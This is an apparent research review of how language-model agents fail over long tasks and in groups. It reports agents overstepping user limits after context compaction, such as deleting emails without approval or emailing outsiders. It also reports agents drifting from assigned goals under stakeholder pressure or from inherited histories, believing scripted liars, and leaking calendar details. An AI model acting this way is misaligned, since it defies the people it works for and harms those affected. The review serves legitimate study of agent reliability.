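By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at the correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Or the models may have approached each turn afresh because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for agents because some harnesses keep earlier reasoning in the context.

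Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, each at least 80% of the time.

Other remedies were less effective. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped on this task, which requires only the current total, but an agent moving a web service to another programming language needs to know what it did last week. Asking models to recheck their earlier sums improved the Gemma models' early results, but the rechecking eventually filled their context windows. Qwen3's reasoning models sometimes made new errors while rechecking.

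It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, but an agent may also do this because it knows no better way, so these shares are rough at best.

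### Goal drift under pressure

An agent can calculate correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, describes an experiment in which an agent managed a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was one trading quarter. One group of stocks suited this goal and the other suited maximising profit, so the agent could not serve both goals.

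Arike and colleagues then pressured the agent with messages that did not instruct it to change its goal. They sent it emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, news of more successful competitors and distracting technical questions. Once the agent began to give way, they also sent it articles praising its new course.

They measured drift by action as

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

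where $\phi$ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, $\phi_b$ comes from a run without pressure and $\phi_e$ from the run under test. An agent that invests 80% correctly when left alone and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2. Drift by inaction is the share of the final portfolio that the agent left in stocks it should have sold, again compared with the undisturbed run. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

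The four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are now old. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two stronger models drifted most in the profit version. When the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely, the drift nearly disappeared.

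That suggests much of it was reinterpretation. A fund manager whose stakeholders keep writing about pollution may reasonably conclude that they want something other than the goal in the brief, and a blunter brief rules that out. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by describing what pension funds needed, and less well when they simply demanded a change.

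In a second experiment, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a temporary means to its real goal of low emissions. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a set size and then switch to the real goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and it sold nearly all the old ones even after 64 quarters of chasing profit, which took up more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Failing to sell old stocks was usually a larger problem than buying the wrong new ones. In the version without added pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the wrong ones despite instructions to sell them, a failure that checking only its new actions would miss.

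The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted, and Arike and colleagues tried to find out why. They first replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so forgetting due to distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. Next they restored the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. The more of these strings the context contained, the more the agents drifted, apparently because they continued the pattern. Arike and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. Producing random strings is also a much cruder kind of imitation than holding on to profitable stocks.

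At the end of each run in the hardest setting, which combined the switch with outside pressure, the agent was asked what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs. The weaker model seems to have lost the goal altogether, but it answered in the same context as its trades, so it could have been continuing their pattern.

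### Drift inherited from another agent

Arike and colleagues also let each of two models continue the other's history. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued a run by GPT-4o mini, it bought wrong stocks for the first time. Most of the differences were not significant, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) built on this idea in a larger study. It used the same trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Claude and Gemini were tested with and without reasoning. The study's score depends on where the fund's money is at each moment, so an agent that corrects itself can return to a score of zero.

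Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero drift for 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues used a strongly worded prompt, which had also helped the older models, but GPT-4o mini drifted under the same prompt, so the newer models are themselves better at resisting drift.

The result changed when a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept pursuing the wrong goal. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably corrected the portfolio within ten quarters. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then had ten more in which it should have switched goals before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 reliably corrected the portfolio in this version. The others put new money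 into the right stocks but kept the old holdings.

Forgetting is a poor explanation for these cases, since most of the models still recognised the goal. Reinterpretation explains some of them. When Menon and colleagues removed a sentence saying that the budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5 mini no longer fully corrected the portfolio. Removing the sentence made little difference for most other models. Imitation is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the inherited drift, but Menon and colleagues did not test it as directly as Sinha and colleagues did with falsified sums.

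A model's earlier work can also keep it from adopting a new goal. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched at once. It is debatable whether continuing to pursue profit was an error, because the new prompt contradicted 15 quarters of apparently approved work.

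Generally obeying the system prompt does not seem to protect a model against drift. When a user message plainly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini and Claude models did, but it was among the models that drifted most after a takeover.

The results depended heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. The drift score measures only departure from the assigned goal, not whether that goal is good, so an agent that moves the sickest patients to the front is scored as drifting.

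Each test offered only two goals, with five or ten random seeds, and the takeover under pressure used a single history by GPT-4o mini. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover better. Still, the situation is ordinary, since a company may move a project from a cheap model to a better one halfway through. The experiments suggest that the better model should get a clean statement of the task and a check of the existing work, either with the old history or instead of it.

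### Rules lost when the history is summarised

In all these experiments the instruction stayed in the context. Compaction can remove it.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" restarted the agent. The agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

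Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept. The comparison between behavior before and after compaction is not quite fair, since the nudge to continue came only after compaction. But when the user repeated the instruction along with the nudge, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

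In the remaining 13 sessions, the agent had the rule in its context. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summariser had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and the agent received this new version. Repeating the rule in such a case gives the agent two conflicting instructions.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) made the stricter comparison, testing the same forbidden request before and after compaction. The nine tasks had rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in their context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When no rule had ever been stated, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so it was often the natural way to fulfil the request.

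Chen then altered the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke no rules with a full history of about 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the figure returned to zero. In a further test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
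| **DeepSeek** | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| **GLM** | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| **Claude** | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Each percentage is the share of episodes, out of 15, in which the agent broke the rule. GLM evidently did well largely because it wrote good summaries, since it did much worse with other models' summaries. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate still ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so Chen's conclusion that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not is slightly too strong.

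Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that resemble what models learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Violations of company rules did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt and the harness excluded that prompt from compaction. The rules most at risk are therefore arbitrary ones that a user adds in conversation.

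Chen's sessions were short and the summaries very brief, which exaggerates the problem. When summaries were capped at 300 words, 88% kept the rule, but only 23% did when the cap was 15 words. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in different tasks. Agents never overstepped their limits when they had the full context or a summary that included those limits, but they did so in 87% of cases when the summary left them out. The tasks came from areas chosen because they produced many violations, so the 87% figure should not be read as an estimate for ordinary work. The absence of violations in the other two conditions is more informative, because it suggests that shortening a history does little harm as long as the rules stay in it.

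It is harder to say how often real summaries lose the rules. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long histories and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Some of these histories joined more than a hundred unrelated conversations, so the loss of a stray remark from the first one is understandable. But even among 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software requests, no method kept more than 28.6%. Summaries of shorter histories kept much more, and in one of the test sets the best kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens.

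*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports less alarming figures for programming work. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Losses slowed after the first compaction, probably because rules that survive the first summary tend to be copied into later ones. In recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

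In the same study, benchmark scores hardly changed when the harness compacted more often. Benchmarks usually check whether the finished program works, and a summary nearly always keeps the description of the program. A developer who tests compaction on such benchmarks could therefore conclude that it is harmless even though the summaries omit users' prohibitions. Compaction may also have caused the forgotten instructions that OpenAI reported on long runs.

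An agent can also lose track of a task that is still in its context. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% of the time when the same task was embedded in a longer history. They failed mostly by losing track of the objective and getting stuck in loops. This is hard to distinguish from self-conditioning based on an agent's behavior, because a failed attempt both pushes the instruction further back in the context and gives the agent a failure to imitate.

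### Running a business

Falsified histories are good for finding causes, but they are a poor test of how an agent performs on its own over a long time. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine business. They chose this business because each part of the work is easy, so a poor result would suggest a lack of coherence over time more than a lack of skill. Performance often deteriorated over long runs. Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and its Arena version has several agents compete with each other.

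The result is hard to attribute to any one of the four explanations. A bad order in March can leave the machine empty or the account overdrawn in April, which makes the agent's later decisions harder even if its judgement is no worse. An agent that stops ordering stock may have forgotten an instruction, misread its bank balance, or be repeating last week's inaction. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer business simulation, makes the related criticism that final scores reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It lists several other simulations of shops and supermarkets, some of which trace gains and losses to particular actions. Tracing them this way would at least locate the first bad decision, and researchers could then rerun the simulation from just before it to see whether the agent repeats it.

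### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Rerunning the same task is how Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied random inconsistency. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They ran each task at least 30 times, in most cases, and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

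Bias is the part of an agent's error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. The paper measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance. Suppose a program has to pass two tests, and one agent always fails only the second while another fails one of the two at random. Both pass half the tests. The first agent gets the same result every time, so all its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The second agent passes each test half the time, so its bias² and variance are both 0.25 on each test and its incoherence is 0.5.

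Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where an agent fixes bugs in real software. In all of these tasks, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median were still more incoherent, although their average score was almost the same.

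Even then, length may not be the cause. An agent that gets lost early in a run will probably take more actions as a result. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for most of them, though we would expect it to rise if length itself caused incoherence. But a larger budget may also give the model more opportunity to correct itself.

When METR ran an agent repeatedly on the same task, the runs usually all succeeded or all failed. But METR recorded only success or failure, whereas Hägele and colleagues looked at which tests failed. A supervisor can learn from a few runs whether a task is too hard, but may need many more to learn what damage a failure could do.

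Larger models did not clearly solve the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, they were more consistent on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance as theory predicts, but an agent cannot average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their data only partly support this. The tasks had clear right answers, and by their own account the training objective was not seriously wrong for any of them. Hägele and colleagues expect the consistent part of the error to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their measure also compares separate runs, so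 it would class an agent as incoherent if it consistently pursued a different wrong goal in each run. If such an agent deleted someone's files, the harm would come from a single run, in which the agent may have been entirely consistent.

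## Experiments on agents working towards a shared goal

A group of agents can search more places at once than a single agent, but no agent sees everything the others see. Agents with a shared goal can therefore do worse together than one of them would alone.

### A dispute between builders

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice a day apart. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers to rule out most groups of agents by default. His example was a request to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird, and both misunderstand. The first makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the orchestrator has to combine them.

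Yan argued that copying the user's request to both subagents doesn't solve this, because the orchestrator has usually learned more from the conversation and its own tool calls. He recommended sharing full trajectories instead of single messages. Even then, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices, such as visual style, and those choices may conflict. His default was a single agent that works through everything in sequence, with compaction when the history gets too long.

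Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a group of agents in which an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 split up research questions for subagents running Claude Sonnet 4. The group scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed.

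The group probably also used far more computing power than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens, although its context window limits how many it can use well.

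The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks were a poor fit for groups, and Yan had no objection to a subagent that only answers a well-defined question. Agents writing the same program can easily break each other's work, while agents searching the web can work without affecting each other's results. Anthropic had also run into misunderstandings like those Yan described. When an early orchestrator told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now prompts the orchestrator to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and clear limits.

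Ten months later, Yan partly changed his mind in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Cognition had found that extra agents help if only one of them writes the code. Its review agent finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of code changes) that Devin writes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The reviewer did best when it had none of the coding agent's context, which qualifies Yan's earlier advice to share everything. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models tend to repeat mistakes they find in their own history, since a fresh reviewer has no such history. But Yan doesn't report how many bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own code, so we can't tell from his figures how much the separate context contributes.

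Yan still considered free negotiation between many agents "mostly a distraction". The problems he listed were about communication. Orchestrators acted as if their subagents had the same information they did, and subagents didn't pass on discoveries that should have changed other agents' work.

### One agent and a group on the same budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups, giving both the same tools, task prompts and token budget. The builders had not made this comparison. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure.

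The groups had four structures. Independent agents worked without any contact, and a final step joined their answers together without checking them. Subagents worked under an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work. Peer agents debated until they reached a consensus. A hybrid structure combined an orchestrator with messages between subagents. The table gives average success rates for single agents and two of the structures:

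| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web browsing | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Peer agents did slightly better than a single agent at web browsing (35%) and office work (66%). Using a group instead of one agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all tasks and structures, so the average is almost useless for predicting how a group will do on any particular task.

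Financial analysis divides easily. One agent can read a company's filings while another reads news about its regulators, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Independent agents achieved 20 of the 28 percentage points gained, so most of the benefit came from dividing the search and the rest from communication. The opposite was true of Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making things from them. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Because the budget was fixed, every message left fewer tokens for the work.

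That budget was small, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial. In practice, an operator who adds agents usually pays for more tokens, as Anthropic did, and so would lose less accuracy but spend more money. Coordination can also make the number of reasoning turns rise faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns, a group with an orchestrator about 28, and a hybrid group about 44.

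Kim and colleagues also measured how errors grew. They report a factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid structure and 4.4 for subagents under an orchestrator. It is easy to misread these factors as ratios of wrong answers. They are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each trajectory. Independent agents could not possibly give 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent that already fails more than half the time. With the study's overall success rates of 37.0% for independent agents and 46.6% for a single agent, the ratio of failures is

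$$\frac{1 - 0.370}{1 - 0.466} \approx 1.18$$

The paper reports this ratio as about 1.1 to 1.3. After the researchers accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, the larger factors had no significant relationship with success.

Having an orchestrator check the agents' work reduced some kinds of error. The rate at which agents left out facts they had already established was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent agents, and 8% for agents with an orchestrator. Adding more communication channels did not help further. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid structure, compared with 1.8% with an orchestrator alone.

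Kim and colleagues suggest that groups of agents tend to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark for bug fixing and command-line tasks, but it is only a rough guide. Peer agents did better at office work than a single agent, which succeeded 63% of the time, and an orchestrator made performance worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The statistical term used to test for such a ceiling was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks.

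The best group size is similarly uncertain. In tests with up to nine Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, performance peaked at seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when groups developed applications, token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. But total token use rose with every added agent, and token use doesn't measure the quality of the application.

### Fourteen ways for a group to fail

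Success rates show which groups of agents fail but not how, so Cemri and colleagues read trajectories for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they drew their failure categories from more than 200 trajectories instead of starting with a fixed list. The trajectories came from seven frameworks, which are ready-made software for running groups of agents. Kim and colleagues report that agreement on the categories reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The collection later grew to 1,642 trajectories, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model did the labelling.

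The taxonomy has fourteen failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, straying from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
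| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little or not at all, checking incorrectly |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* attributes 42% of failures to specification, 37% to misalignment between agents and 21% to verification. These figures appear to come from the earlier, smaller collection, and *Maat* (2026) reports that the latest revision has different percentages.

The 37% is only a rough estimate of how often miscoordination caused failures, because it includes some that can happen to an agent working alone, such as straying from its task or acting against its own reasoning. Conversely, a subagent may disobey its task because its orchestrator's request was vague, but the taxonomy counts this as a specification failure. Automatic labelling adds more uncertainty. When *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several language models the same outputs and definitions of failure, the models disagreed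 about the causes.

Cemri and colleagues also argued, in a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, that better models would not be enough, because even organisations of capable people can fail when badly organised. This was a prediction, since their trajectories date from 2025 or earlier, when models were several generations older. Anthropic's experiments of August 2026 allow a partial test of it with newer models.

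### Searching for flaws and building a game

In the simplest of these experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched for security flaws but hardly depended on one another. They all had the same prompt, with instructions to search 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

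With Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to the core directories, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside them. Counting only flaws in the core directories lowers the communicating agents' rate to about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

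The agents on the forum specialised in particular kinds of flaw and built their own tools, but they missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic expects agents that coordinate this way to eventually outperform independent ones. Testing whether the forum itself helped would require a third group of agents that could search anywhere but could not communicate.

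Agents building one program depend on each other much more. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser, and let each group work for 12 hours. It tried a plain prompt, a prompt that specified which teams to form, and one that made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference. Every game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace no human could follow.

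The models did differ in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. It counted the share of pull requests that the agents merged into the main version of the game. It also calculated how much each agent worked in files that others had written. If agent $i$ wrote a fraction $w_f$ of all its code in file $f$, and other agents wrote a fraction $s_f$ of that file, then

$$\text{code sharing}_i = \sum_f w_f \, s_f$$

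If an agent writes half its code in a file that has no other authors and half in a file where others wrote 75% of the code, its score is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$.

| Model | Merged pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, since agents mostly kept to their own files |
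| Claude Sonnet 5 | Most | Higher than in the other models that merged most of their work |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but most were never merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by not collaborating. Sonnet 5 collaborated and still avoided conflicts, so newer models do seem to fix some coordination failures without a better form of organisation. This counts somewhat against Cemri and colleagues, though they claimed only that better models would not fix every failure. Merging more work did not produce a good game. The merge rate measures whether changes fit together, but somebody still has to decide what the game should be like.

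### Pooling facts and noticing a liar

A group of agents can also fail when it only needs to make a choice. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favored the better one. To choose correctly, the agents had to share their private facts, and the others had to give those facts more weight than the apparent consensus. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and groups of people often get it wrong because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

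Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 discussions, while groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. If four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these other groups did about as well as random voting or worse. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could evidently weigh the evidence, but the groups failed because it was divided among agents that had to share it by talking.

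This supports Yan's original advice to share context, at least when one company owns all the information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in forecasting, where criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. An operator could reduce the risk by having each agent write down its private evidence before any discussion, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

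Agents can also be too quick to believe what they are told. In another experiment, Anthropic had one agent make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar when other scouts contradicted it, but Anthropic didn't warn the agent that a source might be unreliable.

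As one scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible policy, which is to ignore a scout once two others have contradicted it. The scouts followed a script, so the experiment tested one listener's judgement rather than a conversation among agents. An unscripted liar could respond to suspicion or lie only when it mattered most.

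Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would not fix both problems, because a suspicious listener would catch more lies but also dismiss the one colleague who knows something important. But Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so judgement about whom to believe may improve with capability. Anthropic argues that people also rely on reputation, courts and peer review, for which agents have few equivalents.

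### When every agent makes the same choice

Copies of one model often choose the same thing even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work within the shared code) called "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, with each agent making its own project, over half made a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images). The agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

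Identical choices do more damage when agents compete for something scarce than when they pick the same branch name, which is easy to fix. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500.

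This is weaker evidence about similarity than the branch names. An agent that asks more often may get ahead whatever the others do, so a mixed group of models might also have flooded the queue. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

Communication alone may not be enough to make agents cooperate. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Anthropic's agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's total. Unlike the game-builders, these agents had separate interests, as did the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment,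 who matched each other's prices.

Anthropic presents these cases as examples and doesn't say how common they are. The cases show why adding more copies of a model may not add many new ideas, for the same reason that a vote among agents that make the same errors adds little accuracy.

### Scheduling a meeting

Arranging a meeting is simpler than writing a game, but each agent works for a different person and can see only that person's calendar. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, using agents for a fictional professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants. The agents were not told to deceive anyone, and a single agent with all the calendars could have solved either of the two tasks.

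In the first task, each student wanted a separate half-hour with the professor. The professor's agent usually gave out times in the order requests arrived. When a later student could not make any of the remaining times, the agent rejected the request instead of moving an earlier booking. The agents also had trouble ending their conversations. With only one student agent and one professor agent, both running GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 162 messages because they kept acknowledging each other's acknowledgements after booking the meeting.

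In the second task, the professor and all the teaching assistants had to agree on one time. By default, the professor's agent had a separate context for each conversation, so when it wrote to one assistant it did not know what another had just told it. Chugh and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave each agent one context for all its conversations, and in a further test they put everyone into a group chat that delivered messages to all agents in the same order. These are the success rates with three teaching assistants, over ten runs each:

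| How the agents communicated | All agents running GPT-5.4 | One agent, usually the professor's, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context for each conversation | 50% | 0% |
| One context for all conversations | 70% | 100% |
| Group chat | 90% | 90% |

With seven assistants, a shared context raised the success rate of the groups that included Opus 4.8 from 0% to 90%. The gain was large because Opus 4.8 tended to start by asking everyone for their availability, which is useless if the agent cannot combine the answers. GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time straight away, which sometimes happened to suit everyone.

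With the shared context, the professor's agent sometimes sent students updates about meetings that didn't concern them, which is a privacy problem, and some student agents changed existing appointments by mistake. The group chat cut the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 when all agents ran GPT-5.4, but in larger groups that included Opus 4.8, it tended to do worse than the shared context. The agents talked over each other because each started writing a reply before it had seen the latest message. Delivering messages in order didn't prevent this, because nothing determined which agent should speak next.

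Chugh and colleagues also replaced one agent with a disruptive one. An agent that kept making excuses often got the group meeting cancelled or postponed, partly because nobody had said how many people had to attend. In another test, an agent passed on a false claim that an appointment had been cancelled. Some recipients deleted the appointment even though they had recognised that the claim was unverified. When several students' agents each asked about a different weekday, the professor's agent named the events on its calendar in every run, so someone could reconstruct the professor's whole week.

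Chugh and colleagues propose a "social harness", software that would verify who sent a message, control who may speak next, check incoming messages against agreed rules and keep records for later investigation. They haven't tested it as a whole. They report results for only two remedies, the shared context and the group chat, and ten runs per setting are too few to distinguish 80% from 90% with any confidence.

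### Mixed models, different histories and real stakes

In most of these experiments, every agent in a group ran the same model, and it is unclear whether mixing models would help. On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that mixed groups with an orchestrator averaged 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model. Mixed groups of peers scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Yan reports gains from using Claude and GPT models together on the hardest coding problems, but gives no figures. In the scheduling study, whether adding Opus 4.8 helped or hurt depended on how the agents communicated.

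The agents also usually began with the same instructions and no history. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to behave less alike, because their contexts will differ. That should make it rarer for 18 agents to choose the same branch name. But an agent that has kept its own notes for weeks will know things that other agents don't, and most groups in the experiments failed to pool their facts when knowledge was divided in this way.

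In each of these experiments except the scheduling study, a single organisation set up and controlled all the agents. Agents with separate owners also fail in other ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes the case in which an agent never finds out that another agent has the ability it needs. Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for this failure because they derived it from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace.

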